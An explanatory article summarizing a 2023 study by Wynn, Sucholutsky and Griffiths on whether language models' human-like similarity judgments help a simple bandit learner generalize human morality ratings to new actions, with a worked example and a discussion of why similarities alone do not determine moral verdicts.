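Human-like internal similarities could still help a model learn a new kind of judgment from a few examples. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. Some people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and others rated the similarity of each pair.

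The researchers obtained a similarity table from each of 20 language models. For 16 models, they used distances between embeddings of the descriptions. They prompted the other four, all GPT models, to rate how related two actions are. A model's representational alignment was the rank correlation between its table and the human one. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 highest.

They gave each table to a simple learning program that faced a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for its choice. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions, drawn from 25 of the 50, and received a reward close to the human morality score for that action. It then spent another 1,000 turns choosing among the other 25 actions with no further learning.

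The program estimates the score of a new action from its similarity to known ones. If the known actions are unrelated to one another, and we measure scores from the midpoint of 50, the estimate is:

estimated score = 50 + sum over known actions of similarity × (score − 50)

Suppose the program has learned that stealing candy scores 10 and returning a lost wallet scores 90, and it now has to estimate the score for keeping a lost wallet. If its table gives this action a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and 0.1 to returning the wallet, the estimate is 50 − 32 + 4 = 22. If the table instead reflects shared words, the similarities might be 0.1 and 0.8, which gives 50 − 4 + 32 = 78, and the program would choose to keep the wallet.

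On the new actions, tables with higher representational alignment led to higher average morality scores (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer choices that people had rated below 50 (−0.69). The similarities between old and new actions mattered most (0.77 and −0.77), as we would expect from the formula. The programs also learned nine other kinds of rating. Higher alignment went with better choices among new actions for eight of these, including fairness, honesty and loyalty, but brought no benefit for the ninth, how difficult an action is.

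The results were less consistent while the program was still learning. For morality, tables with higher alignment led to slightly more choices rated below 50 (a correlation of 0.14), but also to a higher average score. Wynn and colleagues explain that programs using these tables chose more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer rated near zero. This difference is lost if harmful choices are counted without regard to severity.

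A model whose similarities are more human-like may simply be a better language model, so the correlations alone don't show that the similarities caused the improvement. The researchers found stronger evidence by gradually changing each model's table toward the human one while leaving the learning program alone. Performance improved for every model. They also compared the human table with one based only on the length of each description. On new actions, the human table led to an average morality score of 71 and about 18 bad choices in 1,000 turns, compared with 52 and 438 for the length table.

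### Why similarities don't supply the verdict

In all these tests, the moral judgments came from the feedback. If we reverse the scores in the wallet example, so that stealing candy earns 90 and returning the wallet earns 10, the program with the human-like table estimates 50 + 32 − 4 = 78 for keeping the wallet. Its similarities are still as human-like, but it now uses them to generalize the wrong lesson. Without any feedback, it would estimate 50 for every action.

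The human table also helped with ratings as different as honesty, popularity and enjoyability. The same similarities can support all of these ratings, so they can't determine which actions are right.

In an additional experiment, Wynn and colleagues asked nine language models to rate the morality of the actions unaided. Models with higher representational alignment gave ratings slightly closer to people's. The correlation between alignment and squared error was −0.149, so alignment accounted for about 2% of the variation in that error.

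The same nine models played the bandit game through prompts that listed the rewards seen so far. Alignment correlated only weakly (−0.16) with the number of immoral actions they chose, but they chose so few that there was little room for improvement. Wynn and colleagues think the models did well because they were trained extensively on human preferences and moral reasoning, so a model can avoid immoral choices without especially human-like similarities.
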